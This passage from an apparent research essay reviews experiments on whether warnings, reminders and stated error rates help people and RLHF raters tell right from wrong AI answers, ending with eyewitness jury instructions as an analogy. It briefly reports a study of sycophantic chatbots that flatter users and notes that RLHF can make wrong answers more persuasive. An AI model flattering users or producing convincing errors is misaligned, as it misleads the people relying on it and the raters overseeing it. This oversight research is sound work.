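Other studies have used warnings much like the ones on real chatbots, and most have found little or no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three deliberately ambiguous cases to diagnose, then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. The students changed their minds 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% with one. The title slightly overstates this evidence, because the 95% interval is consistent with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. The students also rarely followed the advice, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous, a change of mind was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

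Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested ChatGPT's disclaimer by placing it after a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on trust in AI or on agreement with the article's claims. A longer passage shown before the article, explaining why AI text can be biased or false, lowered trust in AI but not agreement with the article.

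In a second experiment, the passage specifically mentioned invented statistics and experts, and the new article contained both. Agreement was 0.25 standard deviations lower, but the difference was not significant (p = .07). A correction afterwards did help. It said that the article was misleading and set out criticisms of the theory. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the earlier passage had become more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. This would also explain why a warning worked better in 2024, when some of the errors could be found with only a moment's thought.

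A warning also lowered trust without clearly changing judgment in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure and the version of the banner. It had no significant effect on how right they thought they were in the conflict.

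The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the title implies. The banners' estimated effects on people's belief that they were in the right were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations in the intended direction. The intervals reached about 0.2, so the banners could have changed this belief as much as they changed trust. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about factual mistakes have the same limits.

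Two other studies had similar results. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer didn't affect how people perceived scientific texts written by AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people, information about the risks of using AI for health questions lowered trust but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on it. Their confidence doesn't show how well they can judge this, though, and someone who has just learned about the risks may have good reason to feel less sure.

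Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research of this kind in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they examined. They also pointed out that most studies record whether people relied on an answer, but not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. The results would therefore look the same whether people ignored a warning or checked the answer because of it and missed the error.

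These weak results shouldn't count too heavily against the 2024 experiment. The medical students had an ambiguous case, the readers had a single misleading article, and the other participants were describing a quarrel. None of them had a mix of correct and wrong answers to tell apart, so those experiments couldn't have shown whether a warning helps people do that. Their participants were also using what they read to make up their own minds, whereas Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge the accuracy of one answer after another, which is much closer to a rater's job. The case for showing raters a one-line warning still rests on one experiment, which found a small effect and used a model that is now obsolete.

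The wording might be worth improving in any case. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed people who mostly knew already that AI makes mistakes. They disliked vague reminders of this and preferred direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy", though their preferences don't show which wording works. Blanchard and colleagues saw more promise in telling people where a particular AI system tends to fail, but they found few studies that had tried it.

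## A reminder to verify AI advice on reasoning problems

A survey can show that people prefer to be told directly to check an answer, but not whether telling them works. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested this on 400 people in the United States. Each person answered two logic questions adapted from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. They first answered each question on their own, then read advice from ChatGPT and answered again. A right answer at either stage earned a small bonus.

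The researchers included both right and wrong versions of advice written by GPT-4o and chose at random which one each participant saw. In one logic question, participants read an argument about a supernova seen in 1987. It concluded that current theory is wrong to predict a neutron star where the supernova exploded, because astronomers have found none there. Participants had to choose the fact that best supports this conclusion. The right advice was to choose the fact that sensitive instruments have detected neutron stars much farther away. The wrong advice was to choose the fact that this was the first supernova scientists had watched in progress, and the explanation for it was just as fluent.

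One group saw the advice unaltered. A second saw it end with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the model might lack the full context. A third saw it with the words the model was least certain of highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw the argument or calculation but had to work out which answer it supported.

The reminder is milder than a warning that the answer may be wrong. Participants also could not follow it fully, because the researchers had told them not to consult other sources. They could verify the advice only by rereading the question and thinking about the argument.

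### Measuring reliance

The experiment's measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They object to simply counting how often people end up agreeing with right advice, because some of those people would have given the same answer anyway. Their solution is to ask for an answer before the advice and ignore every case in which the two match. In the remaining cases, Bo and colleagues calculate three figures:

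Reliance on good advice = good advice taken / all good advice

Self-reliance against bad advice = bad advice rejected / all bad advice

Appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice taken / share of bad advice taken

Advice is good if it would have improved the person's answer. In signal detection terms, the first figure is the hit rate H and the second is 1 − F, where F is the false alarm rate. The ratio is H/F, and a ratio of 1 means people take good and bad advice equally often.

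These measures are common but not standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Ten used measures of this kind, ten judged people only by their final decisions, and two used a third scheme. Different interventions had mixed results, which are harder to interpret when the studies don't measure the same thing.

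### Better on logic, not on estimation

The first three columns of figures below come from the paper. The last two follow from them, treating advice taken as an answer approved.

| Advice on the logic questions | Good advice taken | Bad advice rejected | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With reminder | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
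| With uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With answer left unstated | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly (p = .04). Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each made people reject significantly more bad advice. People in those groups also took less good advice, but that drop was not significant.

On the estimation questions, people could move part of the way towards a suggested number, so these questions needed a different definition of taking advice. The researchers calculated the figures three times, first counting any movement towards the advice, then only movement of more than half the distance, and finally only near-complete adoption.

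| Movement that counts as taking advice | Good advice taken, without and with reminder | Bad advice rejected, without and with reminder | Ratio, without and with reminder | d′, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.91 and 0.91 | 0.15 and 0.22 | 1.07 and 1.17 | 0.30 and 0.57 |
| More than half | 0.80 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.47 | 1.32 and 1.38 | 0.56 and 0.57 |
| Nearly all | 0.47 and 0.39 | 0.68 and 0.79 | 1.45 and 1.91 | 0.39 and 0.53 |

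No intervention significantly improved the ratio on these questions. The reminder made people more distrustful in general. They moved less towards the advice on average (p = .03), but their d′ under the middle definition was the same as without the reminder. Leaving the final number unstated did worse, as people then took 45% of the good advice and 45% of the bad under the same definition.

The two tasks may have produced different results because advice on the logic questions was easier to check than advice on the estimates. Everything needed to solve a logic question is on the page, so someone who rereads it can find the flaw in a bad argument. The estimates depended on guesses about the jar. One piece of advice gave an estimate of 887 chickpeas, based on a jar 12 centimetres tall and 7 centimetres wide. The jar held 403, but participants had only photographs and no good way of measuring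 it. The experiment didn't test this explanation, though it fits the earlier finding that readers of a misleading article on economics became warier without being able to find its mistakes.

Neither the reminder nor the other interventions detectably improved final accuracy on either task. On the logic questions, people across all four groups answered 36.0% correctly before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had answered correctly whenever either their first answer or the advice was right.

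Reliance improved but accuracy didn't, partly because most first answers were wrong, so bad advice often only replaced one wrong answer with another. Rejecting that advice counted as correct self-reliance but earned no marks. The rates in the table imply that the reminder would have raised accuracy by roughly four percentage points. With about 200 logic answers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small.

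### What the ratio can hide

The ratio has the same weakness as the discernment gap. It is 1.33 for the unwarned rater in the earlier illustration, and a stricter criterion alone raises it to 1.60. Under the usual assumption of equally wide bell curves, it rises without limit as the criterion gets stricter. Someone who takes almost no advice can therefore have an excellent ratio if they take good advice slightly more often than bad.

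Data from real people show how misleading this can be. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When AI advice contradicted people's first answers, they took it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. A second person who judged the same case without seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong.

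The people who received advice and the second person differ mainly in their criterion, which is 0.63 for the advised people and −0.31 for the second person. Their d′ values are close, at 0.43 and 0.48 respectively, although the ratios of 1.70 and 1.34 make the advised people look much more discerning.

Other scores have the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment published in 2026, explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. They made people follow the advice more, but this effect didn't measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions that the higher score isn't evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

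In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose separating failure to tell good advice from bad from relying on advice too much or too little. They record how often a person takes advice that conflicts with their own answer, then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who takes advice just as often, but always in the cases where it is most likely to help. Any gap between the two comes from the person's failure to tell good advice from bad. If the ideal decision-maker could do better still by taking advice more or less often, that further gain is the loss from relying on advice too little or too much.

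### Whether the logic result survives

The reminder passes this test on the logic questions, at least on average. People took more of the good advice and less of the bad, which a change in criterion alone can't produce. Their d′ rose from 0.26 to 0.70, while the criterion moved by only 0.08. Highlighting uncertain words mainly raised the criterion, by 0.41, and raised d′ by only 0.09, although its ratio also went up. To reach a ratio of 1.62 through strictness alone, people would have had to reject about 90% of the good advice.

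The 0.44 gain in d′ is very uncertain. The paper doesn't report how many cases each rate is based on, but its other figures imply roughly 50 to 65 cases of good advice and 90 to 120 of bad advice per group. With samples of that size, the gain has a standard error of about 0.30 and a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 1.04, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

The p-value of .04 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper's tests appear to be one-sided. In one comparison, two groups both took 80% of the good advice and the reported p-value is .5, whereas a two-sided test would give a value near 1. A two-sided test of the reminder's effect on the ratio would probably have given about .08. The paper also makes 12 comparisons between this ratio and the control group's across the two tasks, so one result below .05 is not surprising.

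The other problem, which more participants would not fix, is that there were only two logic questions. The second asked why cyclists who always choose to wear helmets have fewer collisions, although making helmets compulsory doesn't reduce collisions overall. The reminder may help people with reasoning in general, or the wrong advice on one of these questions may have had a flaw that was easy to see on a second reading. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people use AI, recommends estimating d′ across several items in checking tasks like this one. A trial with raters would need dozens of questions.

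So the reminder is promising enough to test in a larger trial, but the evidence doesn't support much more than that. One advantage is that participants spent about as long on advice with the reminder as on unaltered advice, whereas leaving the answer unstated nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the estimation advice. The researchers doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working once people had seen it many times.

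A warning may also have effects that these measures miss. In Kıyak and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the medical students who saw the warning and kept their first diagnosis explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who kept theirs without seeing the warning (p = .059). If that difference is real, the warning made some students think harder without changing their decisions.

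### Confidence after a wrong decision

Bo and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people took bad advice or rejected good advice than when they made the right choice (p = .02 for all groups together). Ideally, people would feel less sure after a wrong decision than after a right one. Within the separate groups, the difference was significant only for highlighting, which was supposed to show people where to be careful.

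On the reasoning problems, among people who took the advice, those who saw the reminder gained less confidence from bad advice than from good advice (p = .04). No other group showed this difference. The reminder had no such benefit on the estimation questions.

If raters gain confidence from answers that mislead them, keeping only the answers they feel surest about could preserve some of the worst mistakes. The experiment measured changes in confidence but not whether people's most confident answers were more often right, so a developer would have to check this filter against answers that experts had already verified.

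### Raters do not answer first

A rater usually reads the model's answer without first writing down their own, which could make a reminder more or less useful. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first already makes people think, so their participants may have been better prepared than a rater to verify the advice. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, as the advised people in Berger and colleagues' data seem to have done. A rater with no answer to defend may start out more lenient, in which case a little extra strictness would do less harm.

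*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a rater's situation. Its 308 participants could see the AI's response while they answered difficult questions, without first having to commit to an answer of their own. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI's explanation contradicted itself, but such contradictions may become rarer, since the arguments that Wen and colleagues' model gave for its wrong answers became more consistent after RLHF.

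The reliance measures also leave out cases where the rater and the model make the same mistake, which matter a great deal in rating. Suppose a rater already believes, wrongly, that Finland was the first country to give women the vote, and the model gives the same answer. An experiment of this design would drop the case because nobody can tell whether the rater relied on the model. In real rating, the rater would approve the wrong answer and it would go into the training data. A trial with raters should therefore count every verdict.

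A developer could also make rating more like the experiment by asking raters for their own answer before showing them the model's. Berger and colleagues go further and never show people the AI's answer. They accept the first person's answer if it matches the AI's, and otherwise have a second person decide independently. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, but 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person. The method also depends on people being able to answer the question themselves. On a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time on their own, some forms of AI advice with explanations did better than this method. Raters will often have similar difficulty answering specialist questions themselves.

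## Telling evaluators how often the AI is wrong

When raters can't answer a question themselves, they may have to rely mostly on the model's general record. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants questions too hard for most non-specialists and told them that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They tested two ways of helping participants find the model's mistakes, but neither made participants more accurate overall.

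### Two studies of people who knew the AI was fallible

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked (typically about seven minutes a question), and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

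Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation, significantly less than the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong (p < .001) and did not detectably reduce it on the rest.

An earlier experiment found that such help can also lead people to reject more correct answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to judge claims based on Wikipedia. Some read ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, while others read one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. Seeing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73%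 when the verdict was right. If agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as approval, d′ was about 0.74 with one explanation and 0.76 with two, while the criterion rose from −0.76 to −0.23. Seeing both sides therefore made people more inclined to disagree with ChatGPT but apparently no better at telling when it was wrong.

For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Participants gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI and gave a third. One group also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer.

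| Second study | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer, then online research | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and research questions, then online research | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only | 73% | 12 points |
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% | – |

The narrow spread among people who saw the AI's answers suggests that many of them mostly accepted those answers. Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 others, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better, but seeing the AI's answers seems to have pulled people's accuracy towards the AI's.

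Research, which should have remedied this, left participants more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. Over the whole task, they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But many took finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One participant wrote, about a legal question, that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

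A rater checking the answer about Finland could go wrong in the same way. A search for women's suffrage in Finland turns up many pages confirming the 1906 date. Each makes the answer look better, though none shows that Finland was first.

The research questions might have worked better if they had been better written. Experts thought that only 39% of those GPT-4 produced for its 12 wrong answers were likely to steer a non-expert towards the truth. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for almost every correct answer, but their confidence in wrong AI answers still rose.

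All participants who saw the AI's answers received the same statement about its accuracy, so the studies can't isolate the statement's effect. They show that people can know a model is sometimes wrong and still become more confident in its wrong answers.

### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

These results were less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the shorter published version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the earlier attempts at factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when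 people hadn't consulted it at all. A repeat of the study with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The evidence is indirect. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations may be associated with wrong answers even if the conversations help. The pattern also did not appear in a second task, which used long stories that nobody had time to finish. Still, the strategy would be enough to produce the original result.

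Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and a model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. The person answers the 40% correctly and accepts the model's answers on the other 60%, of which 70% are right. The person then scores 82%, better than the model alone, without assessing any of the model's arguments.

Now suppose a better model is right 90% of the time, including on every question the person can answer. The same strategy yields exactly 90%, because the person accepts every mistake the model makes. If the person is sometimes wrong about what they know, the pair does worse than the model alone, as the participants in the first study did. A rater will therefore approve most of the errors left in a strong model's answers.

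A warning can't supply knowledge a rater lacks, because even an exact error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a rater knows nothing about the history of voting and hears that 30 of the 100 history answers in a batch are wrong, they can only give each one, including the answer about Finland, a 70% chance of being right.

### What an accurate error rate should do to the criterion

An error rate is still useful to a rater who has some ability to judge. If approving a wrong answer is exactly as bad as rejecting a correct one, the rater should approve every answer that is more likely to be correct than wrong. Under the usual assumption of equally wide bell curves, the best criterion is:

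c = ln(w / (1 − w)) / d′

Here w is the share of answers that are wrong. The best criterion is 0, or neutral, when half the answers are wrong. If fewer are wrong, it is negative, meaning lenient, and becomes more lenient as the rater's d′ falls, because weak evidence of a mistake should seldom outweigh the AI's low error rate. The table applies the formula to the unwarned and the sharper rater from the earlier illustration.

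| Share of answers that are wrong | Best c at d′ = 0.59 | Correct and wrong answers approved | Best c at d′ = 1.15 | Correct and wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 62% and 38% | 0 | 72% and 28% |
| 30% | −1.44 | 96% and 87% | −0.74 | 91% and 56% |
| 10% | −3.72 | nearly all of both | −1.91 | 99% and 91% |

The unwarned rater's criterion, −0.55, is already too strict for a model that is wrong 30% of the time. Told the true error rate, this rater should therefore become more lenient, which would raise their accuracy from 68% to about 71%. But in practice, being told that 30 answers in 100 are wrong sounds like a reason to be stricter.

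The more lenient rater would also approve 87% of the wrong answers, which a developer is unlikely to want. The problem is that the formula counts the two mistakes as equally bad. If approving a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one, we add ln k to the numerator. A criterion of 0 is then best when k is about 2.3 for a model that is wrong 30% of the time, or 9 for a model that is wrong 10% of the time. So a developer who states an error rate should also tell raters how much worse one mistake is than the other, or they will have to guess.

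This matters little when raters choose between two answers, because that choice involves no criterion. An error rate would help only if it differed between the answers, for example because they came from different models and the rater knew which model wrote each.

### Stating the accuracy or the risk of error

People don't set their criterion with a formula, and the wording of a rate might affect them as much as the number. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in the first of three experiments. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether a patient had a fictitious disease, which depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation and then 25 without one.

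The AI was wrong on ten of the first 60 samples, and all ten had the same mixture of 40% dark and 60% light cells. Before starting, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third experiments, a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased replaced the figures, and the AI's mistakes were instead on samples with 60% dark cells. The third also had a group that worked without AI throughout.

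The first column below gives the error rate on samples where the AI's advice was wrong. The second gives the error rate on the same kind of sample after the AI was switched off. The third covers samples with the reverse mixture of colours, where the AI's advice was right. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Message | Errors when AI was wrong | Later errors without AI | Errors when AI was right |
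|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 6% | 13% |

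Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the two groups that read a figure didn't differ significantly from each other. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

The general warning had an inconsistent effect. It cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. Simply pooling the two experiments gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment stopped people from repeating the AI's mistakes later. Warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never used the AI, while unwarned participants did. But the warned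 and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other at that stage.

Warned participants still accepted correct advice. When the AI was right, their error rates were within about two points of the unwarned groups'. In the third experiment, they also made fewer errors on these samples than people without AI, which suggests they were benefiting from the advice. So where a message worked, it helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice rather than just making them distrust the AI.

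The task made that unusually easy, though. People working alone in earlier versions made between 0% and 6% errors, so the warning only had to get people to look at the picture, and they could then expect to be right. In Recchia and colleagues' studies, by contrast, participants looked for 20 minutes and still couldn't tell whether the AI was right.

At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 17% of the time. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy gave the closest estimate, 22% on average, but followed its wrong advice the most. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong evidently doesn't lead people to act on that knowledge, and a figure read at the start may work mainly by prompting them to pay attention.

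The average also hid the most useful fact about this AI, that it failed on every sample of one kind and on no others. If a model's mistakes are similarly concentrated, say in questions about who did something first, an error rate for each type of question would help a rater more than one overall rate.

### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Seeing an AI make mistakes might be more convincing than reading about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time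 or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often the AI persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Told the right answers | After a record of 100% right | After 50% right | After 0% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
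| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When participants weren't told the right answers, four wrong arguments in a row had no detectable effect on their trust. The first two experiments ended with a question on which the participant had felt unsure, so persuasion was easy. But the third ended with the question that the participant had been most confidently right about, and a consistently wrong AI still talked 48% of people out of their answer. The instructions had warned only that the adviser "may not always be correct" and advised participants to think critically. This warning clearly wasn't enough, but its effect is unknown because every participant in the first experiments read it.

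Participants noticed some of the errors as they happened. In the third experiment, those who never learned the right answers sided with the AI in 81% of the early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They often rejected a bad argument, but then trusted the next one as much as before. Without confirmation that they had been right to disagree, they may not have counted the disagreement as an AI mistake.

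When participants were given the right answers, experience did change their trust, but the change looks more like general distrust than sharper judgment. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, the AI was right for about half the participants. It persuaded people 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. A record of constant error made people less willing to believe the AI but didn't help them notice when it was right. The advantage of true arguments over false ones, measured by changes in confidence, was smaller after a record of constant error than after a mixed one (p = .023). The third experiment can't separate general distrust from sharper judgment, because the AI was always wrong in the last conversation, so distrusting everything it said would have given a perfect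 score.

Like the participants who never learned the right answers, raters usually submit a verdict and move on without finding out whether it was correct. To give them a realistic sense of the model's error rate, a developer would need to include some answers that experts had already checked and tell raters which were right. The developer should expect this to change raters' trust in the model more than their ability to judge its answers.

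### When the stated rate is out of date

A developer may retrain a model many times without changing the notice to raters. Suppose the sharper rater adopts the best criterion for a model that is wrong 30% of the time, and keeps it after the model improves and is wrong only 10% of the time. Out of every 1,000 answers, the results are as follows.

| Model | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
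|---|---|---|---|
| 30% wrong, as stated | 131 of 300 | 66 of 700 | 34% |
| 10% wrong, still stated as 30% | 44 of 100 | 85 of 900 | 66% |

Two-thirds of the rater's rejections were justified with the old model, but only one-third are with the new one. The rater now judges about 86% of answers correctly, less than the 90% they would get by approving everything. Real results are probably worse, because the mistakes that remain in a better model tend to be hard to spot. If the rater's d′ also fell from 1.15 to 0.59, about four in five rejections would be mistaken.

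A stated rate can also be too low. A developer might measure it on ordinary questions and then send raters the difficult ones that can't be checked automatically, where the model is wrong more often. Raters need the error rate for the answers they are judging.

There is little evidence that people carry an outdated warning over to a better model. Vicente and Matute recommend matching warnings closely to a model's actual performance, and cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias. Participants in a study by Jones and colleagues did not adjust to an assistant that was always wrong, which suggests that raters who never learn the right answers won't notice on their own that a model has improved.

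### Raters whose labels train a model

None of the experiments described so far warned people whose preferences would train a model and then measured the effect on their labels or on the model. Recchia and colleagues did not test a warning, but they did train GPT-4o to produce research like that of human evaluators. They used 72 records of online research by the two people who had scored 90% and 88% without AI. The trained model's answers were no more accurate than when they asked it the questions directly.

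A proper test would have to measure how the labels affect a reward model. Errors that differ from rater to rater would largely cancel out in training, but a slight dislike of confident wording shared by all the raters would not, even if it were too small to detect in any one of them. The developer could randomly assign raters to see no error rate, an accurate one or an outdated one, train a separate reward model on each group's labels, and compare how often each model scores the correct answer higher in pairs that experts have checked.

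## Instructing jurors about confident eyewitnesses

Courts have warned jurors about persuasive errors for decades. A juror who hears an eyewitness is in much the same position as a rater who reads a fluent answer. The witness gives a detailed account and shows no doubt, the juror can't check the memory behind it, and many confident witnesses are right. In The Jury Expert's *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (2013), the psychologist Nell Pawlenko and her colleagues report that jurors generally rely on a witness's confidence more than on anything else, although by the time of trial that confidence reveals little about accuracy.

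One reason is that confidence can grow after the event. *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, by the legal scholar Fiona Leverick, describes a study of wrongful convictions in which the mistaken witnesses were all confident at trial, but in 57% of the cases they had been unsure earlier. RLHF may similarly make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

In 2011, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in *State v. Henderson* that jurors needed more help evaluating eyewitness testimony. The court's resulting instruction, *Eyewitness Identification (State v. Henderson)* (2012), took effect in September 2012. Judges tell jurors that memory is not like a video recording, and that a witness's confidence, "standing alone, may not be an indication of the reliability of the identification". They then list other factors to consider. Some concern the crime, such as the lighting, the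 distance and whether the witness was staring at a weapon. Others concern the police lineup, such as whether the officer running it knew which person was the suspect. Finally, judges remind jurors that none of these factors, alone or in combination, shows that a particular witness is wrong.

Jurors therefore hear a warning about confidence, a list of checks and a caution against overreacting. The draft briefing for raters given earlier has the same main parts.

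### Equal doubt about strong and weak evidence

Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the instruction on 335 people recruited online. Each watched a 30- to 40-minute video of a mock trial in which a man was accused of robbing and murdering a gas station cashier. The case depended on one witness, who had picked him out of a set of photographs.

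In the strong version, the officer showing the photographs didn't know which man was the suspect, warned the witness that the culprit might not be there, and used eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no such warning, used five photographs, and immediately afterwards told the witness she had chosen correctly. At the end, the judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a short one based on Florida's, which asks general questions such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory.

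With the short instruction, 23% of the mock jurors convicted on the weak evidence and 26% on the strong evidence. With the New Jersey instruction, the figures were 9% and 12%.

This pattern is general distrust. If a conviction counts as approval of the witness's identification, d′ was 0.10 with the short instruction and 0.17 with the New Jersey one, while the criterion rose from 0.69 to 1.26. Each person judged only one trial, so these figures describe the groups, not individuals. A change in the criterion alone, large enough to cut convictions on the weak evidence to 9%, would have cut convictions on the strong evidence to about 11%, almost exactly the observed rate.

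Even without the New Jersey instruction, mock jurors barely distinguished strong evidence from weak, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The weak version also broke rules that the judge had just read out, including a minimum of six photographs. Because the witness was equally confident in both versions, the warning about confidence could only lower trust in both, as a warning about style does when every answer is equally polished, so any improvement in telling them apart had to come from the list of checks.

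The experiment was too small to rule out a gain. The 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, which includes an improvement as large as the difference between the unwarned rater and the sharper one. The shift towards acquittal is much better established, with the odds of conviction 2.55 times as high under the short instruction.

Papailiou and colleagues consider several reasons why the list didn't help. Jurors may not have known where to draw the line, because the judge mentions "high levels of stress" without explaining how much stress is high. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the differences between the two versions were clear-cut. The judge also took about 15 minutes to read the New Jersey instruction and five to read the short one, so jurors may simply have heard more about the problem. They may also have taken the long warning as a hint that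 this eyewitness was unreliable. Raters could draw the same conclusion about the answers they judge from a long briefing about persuasive wrong answers.

Asking people about the instruction wouldn't have revealed any of this, because both groups were about equally likely to say they had understood the judge and were equally confident in their verdicts.

### The Telfaire instruction and other tests

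American judges had been cautioning jurors about eyewitnesses long before the New Jersey reform. The most common caution comes from a 1972 federal case, *United States v. Telfaire*. Judges who use it tell jurors to consider whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender and whether the identification came from the witness's own memory. Jurors may also consider "the strength of the identification", and critics think this wording encourages them to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

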